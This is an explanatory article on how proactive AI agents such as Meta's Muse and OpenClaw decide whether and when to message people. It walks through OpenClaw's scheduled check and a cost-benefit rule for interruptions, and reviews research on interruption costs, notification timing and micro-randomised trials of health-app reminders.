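# How AI agents decide when and how to contact people

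## What is decided when an AI agent contacts someone on its own initiative?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, an inbox or a calendar. Most such programs wait for a request. A proactive agent can also start an interaction or take a step without being asked at that moment. It may run every half hour to look through its owner's email, or run when something happens, such as a drop in the price of a flight. Either way, it then has to decide whether to tell a person what it found.

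An AI agent's language model decides on the spot, from what it has just read, whether anything is worth sending, and it writes the message. Alarm clocks and calendar reminders also start interactions, but a person sets their content and time in advance. Everything the model decides here makes up the contact decision, which has five parts.

Suppose an assistant checks its owner's inbox and finds a bill due tomorrow. The owner may already be dealing with it, so the assistant must decide whether to mention it, and if so, when. It must choose a channel, such as a push notification, text, email, direct message, group chat or phone call. It must decide what to write, which could be a simple reminder or the amount with a payment link. It must also decide whom to contact, since the owner's spouse may pay the bills, and the company that issued this one might grant an extension.

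These choices depend on one another. A phone call interrupts a meeting, while an email sent at the same minute probably does not, so an agent can't judge the timing without knowing the channel. Even a considerately timed email is useless if the owner opens it the day after the deadline. Wording also matters, because a message with the amount and a link takes a few seconds to deal with, while "you have a bill due" makes the reader search for the bill.

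An agent may decide not to send a message, and a mistake of this kind is hard to notice. People who get a needless message can complain or turn the agent off, but they usually discover that they missed a necessary one only when something goes wrong, such as being charged a late fee, if they discover it at all.

### Who is sending, and for whom

When a bank, shop or game uses a messaging system to contact its customers, it picks the moment that serves its own metrics, such as opens or purchases. The customer bears the interruption cost, meaning the time, errors, stress or annoyance a message causes. A personal assistant writes to its owner, who both benefits from the message and is interrupted by it, at least as long as the assistant's maker has no separate interest in the assistant being opened often. An agent can also write to third parties for its owner, such as a landlord or a seller.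 The owner then benefits, but the person interrupted never installed the agent and cannot change its settings.

Whether and when an agent sends a reminder about a bill depends partly on whom it works for. A customer who forgets a bill loses money to the late fee, which the company collects. A reminder from the company's own system therefore reduces its income from fees, though it may gain goodwill. The customer's assistant and the company's billing department could have the same information and still have reason to send a reminder at different times, or one of them might have reason not to send one at all.

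Millions of people now use an AI assistant that can contact them first. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it "proactively helps people meet their goals". Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026) reported that Muse keeps working after the owner closes the app and makes unprompted suggestions; one sample message in the launch graphic offers to order Halloween costumes. People reach it through its own app or WhatsApp, and according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) it can also send email and negotiate on its owner's behalf, so it can contact third parties too. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up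 accounts in the first month and a half. Fewer use it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, citing internal data from some weeks after the launch, put the number who prompted Muse at least once a week above 3 million and the number who used it in any way above 4 million.

Google followed in November 2026. *Google Messages gets Gemini Tasks integration* (Sood, 2026) describes a test version of Google's texting app in which the Gemini assistant can text its owner first, with price drops, parcel deliveries, subscription renewals and a daily briefing. So far this works only in the United States and only for people who have turned on Gemini Tasks, a feature that Google has opened to free users in six countries. The texts travel over RCS Business Messaging, the system that companies use to text their customers.

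The model has little choice about some contacts. Constantin reported that Muse runs behind a separate system called Sentinel, which lets low-risk tasks through and asks the owner before anything consequential. Each request for approval interrupts the owner, so a cautious agent interrupts more often than a reckless one. Some requests will come at bad moments because the work has stopped until somebody answers.

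### The OpenClaw heartbeat, step by step

OpenClaw, created by Peter Steinberger, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Its public manual describes each step from the timer going off to the message being sent. In March 2026 the United Nations University described it as a program that runs permanently in the background, checks in on a "heartbeat cycle", reads files and sends emails while its owner sleeps.

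The heartbeat was originally a separate mechanism. According to an earlier edition of OpenClaw's manual, the software in its usual configuration sent the model a standing prompt every 30 minutes, telling it to read a checklist file, follow it, and answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. The manual changed in the second half of 2026. According to OpenClaw's announcement, release 2026.8.1 brought scheduled work together under the name Automations. The developers then retired the separate heartbeat. Under the current rules, described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a periodic check is an ordinary automation job, which is a stored instruction with its own schedule, prompt and delivery settings. The cycle remains, and first setup creates one job, the "Proactive check", which goes through the following steps.

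A timer starts the agent every 30 minutes unless the language model's provider supplies a different initial interval. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, a job can also start once at a set time, when a command finishes, or when a log line matches a pattern.

Before any model runs, the scheduler checks some fixed conditions, which may include the time of day. An owner can give a job active hours, such as 08:00 to 22:00. Outside those hours, the scheduler skips recurring checks but holds one-off jobs until the window opens, so a reminder set for 23:00 goes out at 08:00. A job without active hours can run at any time of night. The time zone also has to be right. OpenClaw reads active hours in the owner's configured zone by default but treats a timestamp without a zone as UTC. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns users that Claude's scheduled jobs default to UTC and that Claude may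 guess the zone if the user doesn't name one. A message meant for 09:00 in California but scheduled in UTC would arrive at 01:00 in winter.

The Proactive check also waits until the agent is idle. The scheduler holds the job back while other jobs or conversations are running, which can postpone a check indefinitely on a busy shared installation. Whether the owner is idle, asleep or in a meeting has no effect. The last condition depends on the private notes a job can carry, which OpenClaw calls scratch. The scheduler skips the run if the notes contain an explicitly empty checklist, but goes ahead if there are no notes at all.

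Next the model receives its prompt. The manual's example of a monitoring job tells it to look in the notes for newly blocked work, and ends: "Report changes that need attention; otherwise reply NO_REPLY." OpenClaw advises owners to name the sources the agent should check and to stop it from inferring old tasks from past chats. It also advises them to put friendly check-ins in a separate job with its own schedule. The earlier edition combined monitoring with an occasional "anything you need?" during the day, an instruction that always gives the model a reason to send a message.

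In the Proactive check, the model reads what it has been told to read, then writes either a message to the owner or the string NO_REPLY, so the same step decides whether to contact the owner and what to say. Some researchers instead train a separate gate, a component that decides whether to send a message and leaves the writing to another component. The Proactive check has no gate, so the model that looks for something to report also judges whether it is worth sending. The prompt's only criterion is the words "need attention". It includes no measure of how disruptive an interruption would be and no information about what the owner is doing.

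If the answer is NO_REPLY, the scheduler sends nothing. The model can also record a result without sending it, for the owner to inspect later. Otherwise the scheduler sends the text. OpenClaw's *Automations* lists the possible destinations as a chat channel, a webhook (an automatic call to another program) or nowhere, and the Proactive check uses the owner's direct messages. According to OpenClaw's *Automation delivery*, the software looks for a direct-message address positively identified as the owner's, and if it finds none, it does not guess or fall back on the last group conversation. This prevents it from posting a private reminder in a group chat. In the earlier edition, a heartbeat sent nothing outside the program until the owner chose a destination, but the Proactive check messages the owner by default.

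The migration removed the old heartbeat's suppression of duplicate messages, so the same update can now reach the owner more than once. OpenClaw has stricter limits on alerts about its own failures. By default, it sends an alert only after two failures in a row, waits an hour before sending another, and treats repeated failures with the same cause as one incident. The main limits on ordinary messages are the timer and the model's decisions about whether to send one. At one message per check, a half-hourly timer allows 48 a day, or 28 with active hours from 08:00 to 22:00.

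Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a very similar loop. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the loop runs only between turns, merges missed checks into one, handles any waiting user message first, and lets the model end a check silently in messaging apps. The prompt also tells the model to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed. In the page's worked example, a user asks the agent to watch a software test and summarise the result when it finishes. Fifteen minutes later, the agent reports that the test is still running and that it has nothing to report, which shows how hard it is to get the model to stop when nothing meaningful has changed.

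In OpenClaw, settings determine the recipient and channel in advance, a timer determines when a message is possible, and the model decides only whether to write and what to say. Waiting is often the best choice, but on a fixed schedule it is awkward for the model to delay a message by, say, an hour. It can only stay silent, perhaps leave itself a note, and rely on a later check to raise the matter again. An optional setting called pacing lets the model propose the time of its next check, within limits set for the job.

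### When a message is worth the interruption

The standard rule is that an agent should contact a person now only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of interrupting them. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, gave this rule a basis in decision theory in 1999 in his work on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the software may take the next step. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, organises the field around the same rule and finds two bodies of research that hardly cite each other. Work on interruption from 1999 to 2017 treated the burden rigorously, but its software could do little for the person it interrupted. Builders of proactive agents since 2024 have capable software but deal with the burden piecemeal, accounting for false alarms in some work and for mental load or computing time in other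 work.

Let p be the probability that the person needs the message, B what they gain from it if they do, and C what they lose by being interrupted. The agent should write now only if p × B is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C / B. This threshold rises with C, so the more a message disturbs the person, the surer the agent has to be that they need it.

The bill is due tomorrow, and the late fee is 35 dollars. Based on the owner's habits, the agent estimates a 0.3 probability that the owner has forgotten the bill and will not remember it in time. A reminder is then worth 0.3 × 35 = 10.50 dollars, if the owner pays on receiving it. The owner is in a meeting, where an interruption costs 12 dollars, so writing now would lose 1.50 dollars on balance and the agent waits. An hour later the meeting is over and an interruption costs 2 dollars, so writing gains 8.50 dollars and the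 agent sends the reminder. The probability threshold for sending was 0.34 during the meeting and 0.06 after it, and the agent's estimate of 0.3 lies between the two.

All of these numbers are invented. Experiments measure interruption in lost time, errors and reported stress, and converting those to dollars requires a further assumption. The 0.3 is no more reliable, since an agent that reads only the inbox may not know that the owner has already paid by phone.

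The rule can also lead an agent to write too early. Suppose the meeting is dull and an interruption costs only 6 dollars. The benefit now exceeds the cost by 4.50 dollars, so under the rule the agent should send the message, even though waiting an hour still gains 8.50. An agent that writes as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost will often interrupt people shortly before a much better moment, so it has to compare writing now with the best later opportunity as well as with silence.

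Waiting has that value only while the bill can still be paid. If the cut-off were half an hour from now, before the meeting ends, a message in an hour would be worth nothing, and the agent would have to choose between interrupting the meeting and not sending a reminder at all. At a cost of 12 dollars and a probability of 0.3, it should stay quiet and accept the risk of the fee. If the owner had missed the last two bills, so that the probability was 0.5, the reminder would be worth 17.50 dollars and the agent should interrupt. With the original deadline of tomorrow, it should wait even at a probability of 0.5.

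The ordinary case falls between those, with the agent unsure whether it will get a later chance. The owner might board a plane straight after the meeting, for example. In the dull meeting, waiting is better than writing at once if the chance of missing the later moment is below about 47 per cent, because a 53 per cent chance of 8.50 is worth about 4.50, the same as writing at once.

The same calculation applies to the choice of channel. An email during the meeting might cost only 50 cents, and if there is a 0.6 chance that the owner reads it before the deadline, it is worth 6.30, a net gain of 5.80. That is better than sending nothing but worse than sending a text an hour later.

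So far the person who benefits from the message has also been the one it interrupts. If the agent instead writes to the owner's sister and asks her to pay the bill, the owner keeps the 10.50 and the sister is interrupted. Weighing the benefit against the interruption then also requires a premise about how much of her time the agent may take to save the owner money. The sister did not choose the agent and has had no chance to agree to such a premise.

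## What does an interruption cost the person interrupted?

Deciding whether a message is worth sending requires a value for C, the loss to the person it interrupts. The bill example assumed one. Psychologists have studied interrupted tasks since the 1920s, and since about 2000 computer scientists have timed office workers, counted their errors and asked how annoyed they felt. Their results give no single value for C. Depending on the moment and on what the researchers measured, a message kept people away from their work for half an hour, slowed their thinking for a few seconds, or took no time but caused a good deal of stress.

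### The same message at a better or worse moment

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether the timing of an interruption matters when the message stays the same. To find the natural pauses in a task, called breakpoints, they showed 25 people screen recordings of three office tasks (correcting a document, summarising a short video and finding a publication on a university website) and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. Agreement among the viewers ranged from 60 to 80 per cent. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that an interruption would be least disruptive at a breakpoint that most viewers recognised, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and most disruptive in the middle of a step, such as during typing.

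Sixteen students then did the tasks themselves, in 12 trials each. In most trials a full-screen window appeared with the opening paragraph of a news story, and the student had to pick a headline for it before going on. An experimenter watched the student's screen from a second computer and triggered the window at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment or a random one. After each trial the student rated the experience on scales from 0 to 5.

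Annoyance was 56 per cent higher when students were interrupted at the worst moments than at the best, frustration 49 per cent higher and time pressure 55 per cent higher. Students also rated the program as 43 per cent more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. (Elsewhere in the paper, Adamczyk and Bailey call the annoyance result a 56 per cent reduction, which would be a larger difference, since a 56 per cent rise is equivalent to a 36 per cent fall.) When the interruption came had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them, although the software logged times only to the second.

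Some of the annoyance arose because, in the video task, the worst moment fell during the clip and the window covered the picture. The best moments also had a weaker advantage over random moments than over the worst ones. Annoyance was 43 per cent higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with 16 students that difference was not statistically significant. The best moments were clearly better than random ones only on time pressure. An agent that runs on a half-hourly timer, as OpenClaw does, writes at effectively random points in its owner's work, so its owner would probably gain less from better timing than the gap between the best and worst moments suggests.

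Bailey and Konstan (2006) did find a loss of performance on simpler tasks, such as adding, counting and reading. They showed people news headlines or a question about the stock market either during a task or between two tasks. Interruptions during a task lengthened it and roughly doubled the errors.

### Getting back to work

Laboratory tasks last a few minutes, and participants have nothing else to do afterwards. To study ordinary work, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged 2,267 hours of computer activity by 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. On average, an employee received about four email alerts and three chat alerts an hour. Employees switched to the program that sent the alert within 15 seconds for 41 per cent of email alerts and 71 per cent of chat alerts. Iqbal and Horvitz treated these switches as caused by the alerts.

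After an email alert, employees took nearly ten minutes to return to any of the programs they had left. They then took another 16 and a half minutes on average to become properly active again in the earlier work, or 11 minutes after a chat alert. In 27 per cent of cases, they had still not gone back to the window they had been using two hours after first returning to one of those programs.

The email total of about 26 minutes probably overstates the time lost to a typical alert. The standard deviation on the 16 and a half minutes was 27 minutes, so some very long absences pull the average up and the typical delay was shorter. The study also had no comparison group. People who switched to email within two seconds may have been ready for a break, and the other messages they read there may have needed reading anyway. All 14 employees the researchers interviewed said they habitually checked email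 without any alert.

According to the logs, people spent much of the time on things other than the message. Once they had left their work, they opened other emails, checked web mail and switched to other programs, and in interviews they seemed largely unaware of how long this took. A reminder that takes ten seconds to read can therefore keep someone away from what they were doing for a long time, especially if it arrives in an inbox full of other things to do.

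### Faster work and more stress

People can also make up the lost time. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German students, to play a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each participant answered one set of 12 emails without interruption and two sets while a "supervisor" asked questions by phone or chat roughly every two minutes. In one interrupted set, the questions concerned personnel, such as how many employees were in the department that day. In the other, they were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 people.

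Participants took 22.8 minutes to finish the emails without interruptions. With interruptions they took 20.3 minutes when the questions were related to the emails and 20.6 when they were not, not counting the time spent on the questions. The interrupted emails were a little shorter but just as polite, and they contained no more errors. However, stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale and frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5, and participants also reported more time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they know they will lose.

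Phone calls and chat messages had the same effect, but participants were told to answer both immediately, so chat lost its main advantage, that a message can wait. Questions related to the task were no less stressful than unrelated ones, although office workers in an earlier field study had described interruptions about their current task as helpful. An agent's maker therefore can't assume that a message will cause little stress just because it is on topic.

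Each condition lasted only about 20 minutes, and the researchers could not say whether people would get used to the interruptions or the stress would build up over a day. Their result also conflicts with *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper co-written by Robert Marsh, which reports longer task times and no effect on stress, pressure or flow. This may be because Mark's participants could save time by writing shorter emails, which isn't possible in a task with a fixed number of steps.

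These stress figures are all self-reports. In 2012, Mark, Voida and Cardello measured stress with heart-rate monitors instead. They cut 13 office workers off from email for five days. The workers spent longer in each computer window, and their heart rates showed less stress. But cutting off email also removes the work that email brings, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of alerts alone.

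### A notification that nobody opens

A message can distract people even if they ignore it. In 2015, Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert gave more than 150 students at Florida State University a standard test of sustained attention. The Benton Institute's *Push Notifications Are as Distracting as Phone Calls* reports that students did worse when they heard a notification, even if they ignored the text or call, and that a short ping hurt their performance as much as a ringing phone. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're A Distracted Driver Even When You Ignore That Text* adds that a notification can distract as much as answering the phone. That comparison is less direct because the students never used their phones during the test, so the researchers compared their results with those of earlier experiments on people who did.

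In a newer experiment, *Attention hijacked*, Fournier and colleagues measured how long the distraction lasts. Smartphone-style notifications appeared on screen while people took the Stroop test, in which they name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the word itself, such as "blue" printed in red. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports that the researchers divided 180 students into three groups. One group believed the computer was linked to their own phones and the messages were theirs, one saw messages they knew belonged to somebody else, and one saw only blurred shapes that moved like notifications.

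Students in all three groups worked more slowly for about seven seconds after a notification. The effect was strongest in those who thought the messages were their own, and in that group it was stronger when a message seemed more relevant. This suggests that a personal assistant's messages would be especially disruptive, because they nearly always concern the person who receives them.

The slowdown lasted seven seconds, so each notification took away less than seven seconds of work. The students received more than 100 notifications a day on average. If every one had this effect, they would add up to some 12 minutes of slower thinking a day, but nobody has measured a whole day. Students who received more notifications and checked their phones more often also slowed down more, while total screen time had little relation to the slowdown. Frequent notifications may make people more distractible,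 or distractible people may leave more of them switched on. *Influence of Smartphone Notifications on Behavior and Eye Movement Parameters* (Upshaw, 2025) also linked weaker self-regulation to greater distractibility, so the same message from an agent may disrupt one owner more than another.

### Why breakpoints cost less

The usual explanation for the advantage of breakpoints comes from a theory of memory that the psychologists Altmann and Trafton published in 2002. They treat an unfinished goal as an ordinary memory, which fades while a person attends to something else and competes with newer goals. To resume the task, the person has to recall the goal, which they can do if they rehearsed it before leaving or if they see something that reminds them of it.

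Someone moving a paragraph to another page has to remember that they have copied the text, where it should go and which sentence will need rewriting. If the phone rings at that point, they may have to reconstruct all three afterwards. A minute later the paragraph is in place and they have little left to remember. The next step is probably a familiar one they can recall without much effort.

Several observations fit this account. The employees whom Iqbal and Horvitz studied often finished a paragraph before they followed an alert, as if to leave their work in a state they could return to. They also returned sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible than to windows covered by other windows. Hodgetts and Jones found in 2006 that people resumed a puzzle faster if they had seen cues to it in the short interval before the interruption began. Unlike a full-screen window, a ringing phone provides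 such an interval.

The theory also predicts that some moments that seem good for an interruption are bad. When a person has achieved the main goal and only a small final step remains, such as taking the original out of a photocopier, an interruption just before that step makes them more likely to forget it. In two of Adamczyk and Bailey's three tasks, the supposedly best moment came just before the student saved the document. The researchers recorded times and ratings but not whether anyone forgot to save.

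Breakpoints suit messages that can wait and have nothing to do with the task, but someone who is stuck may need help in the middle of it. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people knowledge questions and offered them explanations from a language model. Depending on the condition, the explanations came when skin sensors and mouse movements suggested that the person was struggling, at deliberately wrong moments, or at random. People answered 62 per cent of questions correctly with the well-timed help, against 41 per cent in the comparison conditions. Some of that gap reflects how bad the deliberately mistimed help was. Still, this kind of message worked best at moments of high mental effort, which a system following the breakpoint rule would have avoided.

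### Waiting for a breakpoint in real products

The largest field test took place at Yahoo! JAPAN, which began joint research with Tadashi Okoshi of Keio University in January 2016. They built a system that held back notifications from the company's app until the phone detected a likely breakpoint. Tsubouchi and Okoshi (2017), in *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild*, report that the system ran for 21 days with more than 680,000 users, who responded significantly faster to the delayed notifications.

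That is good evidence that people notice or act on a message sooner when it arrives at a pause. It is weaker evidence that the message disrupted them less, because someone can respond quickly and still lose their train of thought or feel harassed. Yahoo! JAPAN (2017) said it aimed to suggest, at the right moment, information that users want or do not yet know they want, which is a goal about uptake. The system also controlled only the company's own notifications. If every app on a phone waited for the same pause, their messages would all arrive together and fill it.

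The most direct test with an AI assistant is much smaller. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, several of whom work at JetBrains, added a proactive feature to a JetBrains code editor. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their normal projects. The feature offered suggestions about code quality when a developer gave the assistant an ambiguous instruction, declined an edit the assistant had proposed, or had just made a commit (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history).

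| Moment of the message | Messages | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | not stated |
| After an ambiguous instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a declined edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

A commit is a typical breakpoint, and one developer said that at that point you are "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". Another compared the messages sent after a declined edit to advertising. The rates stayed fairly stable over the five days, but the number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8, and the people who stopped may have been those who liked the messages least.

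The rows differ in the kind of message as well as its timing. After a commit, a pop-up in the corner offered to review finished work. After a declined edit, a message next to the cursor offered more of the kind of help the developer had just turned down. People might ignore a second offer after rejecting the first, whatever the timing. The samples are also small. Even if each message were an independent test, the gap of 21 percentage points between commits and declined edits could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 37, and messages to the same developer are not independent.

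Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion in chats the assistant started, compared with 101 seconds in chats they started themselves. They interpreted this as a benefit of good timing. But the chats the assistant started also contained more ready-made patches, which developers can apply directly, and fewer example snippets, which take longer to understand. The statistical test also required matched pairs of chats, but the researchers drew 33 of the 50 developer-started chats at random to get equal numbers.

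"Opened" means only that a developer looked at the suggestion, not that they used it, and only 27 per cent of the developers called the suggestions reliable. In earlier sessions with seven other developers, the researchers learned that people often rejected a suggestion because they were switching tasks, not because they disliked it. A company that counts opens cannot learn any of this from the count. Its data look the same whether someone glances at a notification, loses track of a difficult paragraph and swipes the message away, or was bored and swiped it away. To learn that the interruption was worse for the first person, Mark and colleagues had to ask their participants how stressed they were, and Iqbal and Horvitz had to log everything the employees did for the rest of the session.

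### Batching, and what silence costs

A system that cannot detect breakpoints can still interrupt people less often by batching its messages. Fitz and colleagues tested batching in 2019 in a two-week experiment with 237 smartphone users. They randomly assigned people to receive notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. People who received three batches a day felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones, and less stressed, than those who got notifications as usual. People who received none gained few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out.

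Pielot and Rello found similarly mixed effects in 2017, when 30 volunteers went 24 hours without notifications. The volunteers felt less distracted and more productive, but also less connected to friends and family, and some became anxious because they could not reply as quickly as others expected. About two-thirds planned to change how they handled notifications, and two years later half were still following their plans.

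Participants in both studies knew which treatment they were getting, and both studies relied largely on self-reports, so three batches a day may have helped partly because people expected them to. Lindqvist, a researcher at Aalto University, already publicly recommends checking messages twice a day and replying in one session, in a university release republished by Digital Information World (2026). He bases this advice on findings about phone use and stress, but his team's paper did not test that schedule.

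People still interrupt themselves when alerts are off. For *Notifications and Awareness* (2010), Iqbal and Horvitz logged office workers' activity for two weeks, with and without email notifications. Without them, some people concentrated better, but others checked their inbox more often to see whether anything had arrived. An agent's owner may well check on it in the same way, because its silence can mean that nothing needs attention, that the agent has misjudged something important, or that the program has crashed. OpenClaw's alerts about repeated failures rule out only a crash.

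Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, found this happening while people waited for agents to finish a job. They interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work in case it made a mistake, and felt they were wasting their time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven reported turning to their phones or social media, which sometimes absorbed them for longer than they had intended. One reported regularly missing the moment when a job finished, even while watching for it.

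The interviewees wanted to fill the gap with something they could look at when they chose, not with pop-ups. The researchers therefore built a side panel that showed the agent's decisions and possible next steps without requiring a response. In a test, 16 people switched away from their task less and felt less scattered with the panel than without it. But their mental workload rose, particularly when the panel's suggestions came too often or were too far ahead of what the agent was doing.

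## Can software tell when a person is open to a message?

An agent can wait for a good moment only if it can recognise one. In the JetBrains editor, a commit marked the end of a piece of work, but much of daily life gives a device no such signal. Developers of health apps constantly face this problem, because advice to take a walk is useless to someone who is driving. They have run more careful experiments on timing than most other senders of messages.

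*Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, by Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues, defines a just-in-time adaptive intervention as a design that aims to give the right type and amount of support at the right time by adapting to a person's changing state and surroundings. The designer of such an app must specify when it may act, what it may send, what it must know about the person, and the rules that use that knowledge to decide what to send, if anything. The designer also sets a short-term goal, such as a walk this afternoon, and the long-term goal it serves. OpenClaw's Proactive check has a timer but no rules about the owner's state.

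### Needing help and being able to use it

A person may need support at a moment when they can't take it in. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* distinguishes vulnerability, when someone is susceptible to a bad outcome, from receptivity, when they are able and willing to receive and use support. In the bill example, the owner is vulnerable because they may have forgotten the bill, and the meeting may make them less receptive to a reminder.

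People can be less receptive to messages when they are vulnerable. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which happy and energetic people were more available for interruptions than stressed people. An app that waits for receptive moments may therefore send its relaxation exercises mostly to people who are already relaxed. If it reacts to signs of stress instead, it reaches people who need help but are less able to respond, and a seller could use the same trigger to exploit them.

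Apps are better placed to detect when a person needs support than when they are open to a message. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression*, a review, found that most of the measurements these apps took could have indicated vulnerability but not receptivity. The simplest solution is to ask. In *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, a two-week study of older adults with cognitive decline, a chat program first asked a question to find out whether the person needed encouragement. It then asked whether they felt able and willing to do an activity later that day, and suggested one, such as a 30-minute walk, only if they said yes. In the evening it asked whether they had done it. Asking gives a direct answer, but each question also interrupts the person.

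### How a micro-randomised trial works

In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers assign each person to a group once and compare the groups at the end. This shows whether an app helps overall but gives little information about when it should send a message. In a micro-randomised trial, the app chooses at random whether to send a message, many times for each person. An early example tested HeartSteps, an app that encourages short walks. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a statistical paper that reuses the trial's data, describes the design.

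The researchers first fix the decision points, the moments when the app may send something. In HeartSteps, each of 37 adults chose up to five times of day, about two and a half hours apart, and took part for 42 days. That makes at most 7,770 decision points in total.

The app checks at each decision point whether the person is available. HeartSteps sent no suggestion if a person's wearable tracker showed they were already walking. Researchers leave unavailable moments out of the comparison, so the result holds only for moments when the app could reasonably have sent something.

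If the person is available, the app decides at random whether to send a message. Over many such decisions, moments with and without a message have about the same mix of moods, weather and workloads, so a difference in what people do next is due to the message. Without randomization, an app that suggested walks mainly on sunny days would seem to cause walks that people would have taken anyway.

The app then records a short-term outcome, such as the number of steps in the next half hour. Bidargaddi, Schrader and colleagues (2020), in *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support*, advise measuring it over the shortest period in which a change is likely. Finally, the researchers compare the average outcome for moments with a message to the average for moments without one. They can repeat the comparison for subsets of moments, such as weekends or evenings, to see when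 messages have the most effect.

The design needs moments that recur. A daily medication reminder gives more than 100 random draws per person in a four-month study. Bidargaddi, Schrader and colleagues warn that, unless the trial is enormous, the method does not suit help that people need only in rare emergencies, such as a suicide attempt. Likewise, an AI agent's routine reminders would supply plenty of draws, but its rare urgent warnings would supply almost none, and withholding one by chance could do real harm.

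### A worked example: the Drink Less app

Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol, used to remind every user at 11:00 to fill in a drinking diary. Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction*, examined the records of 19,233 users and found them about four times as likely to open the app in the hour after the reminder as in the hour before it. That comparison cannot show how much of the increase the reminder caused, since people may have more time at 11:30 than at 10:30.

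Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, removed this ambiguity with a micro-randomised trial. They moved the message to 20:00 because many users already opened the app in the evening and heavy drinking is more likely then. Every evening for 30 days, the app chose at random whether to send each of 349 users the usual reminder (30 per cent probability), a newly written message (30 per cent) or nothing (40 per cent).

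| Drawn at 20:00 | Evenings | Opened the app within an hour | Opened it within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reminder | 3,112 | 13.1% | 34.2% |
| New message | 3,146 | 12.2% | 35.1% |
| Nothing | 4,212 | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Across both kinds of message, users opened the app within an hour on 12.6 per cent of evenings with a message and 3.6 per cent of evenings without one. The ratio is 3.5, and the difference amounts to one extra visit for every 11 messages. After adjusting for age, drinking level and recent use of the app, Bell and colleagues found almost the same ratio, 3.52.

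Over 24 hours the figures are 34.7 and 28.0 per cent, so the gain shrinks to 6.7 points, or one extra visit for every 15 messages. Two or three of the nine extra visits that 100 messages produced in the first hour would therefore have happened later anyway, and a sender who looked only at the first hour would count them as gains.

The trial sent messages at only one time of day, so it measures the effect of sending a message but not the effect of timing. To measure timing, researchers have to compare the gain from a message at one moment with the gain at another. In an invented example, 20 per cent of people open an app after a message at 12:30, against 10 per cent without one. At 20:00 the figures are 30 and 26 per cent. More people open the app after the evening message, but that message adds only four visits per 100 sent, while the lunchtime message adds ten. Someone who counted only total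 opens would choose the evening, when most of those people would have opened the app anyway.

### What remains after the first hour

The effect of the Drink Less message weakened only slightly over the month. The estimated ratio was 3.85 on the first day and fell by 0.7 per cent a day, which would bring it to about 3.1 by day 30, though the data are also compatible with no decline. Receiving a message the day before also made little difference to the effect.

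The messages did much less to keep people using the app. Bell and colleagues gave one further group a fixed reminder at 11:00 and another no messages at all. Users typically stopped using the app after 11 days both with the fixed reminder and in the trial with random draws, and after 7 days without messages. Chance could easily explain that gap. The researchers had planned for 2,000 users but recruited 598, so they could have missed a real effect of this size. People without messages visited less often but stayed slightly longer, 43 seconds per visit against 36 with the fixed reminder.

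Opening an app also doesn't necessarily lead someone to drink less. *Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care*, a later randomised trial, compared the app with the National Health Service's web page of advice, using weekly alcohol consumption after six months as its main outcome. One group got the whole app, including its diary, goals, plans and reminders, so the trial cannot show the separate effect of the reminders or their timing.

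A study with a more demanding outcome found a much smaller effect. In *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues (2018) followed 1,255 users of JOOL, a commercial well-being app for office workers, over 89 days. At most once a day for each person, the app chose at random, with even odds, whether to send a message with a health tip at one of six times between 08:30 and 20:30. Success meant that the user filled in ratings of their sleep, energy, eating and so on within 24 hours. A message made this 3.9 per cent more likely. That is a relative increase, so if 50 in 100 people would have done it unprompted, about 52 would do it after a message.

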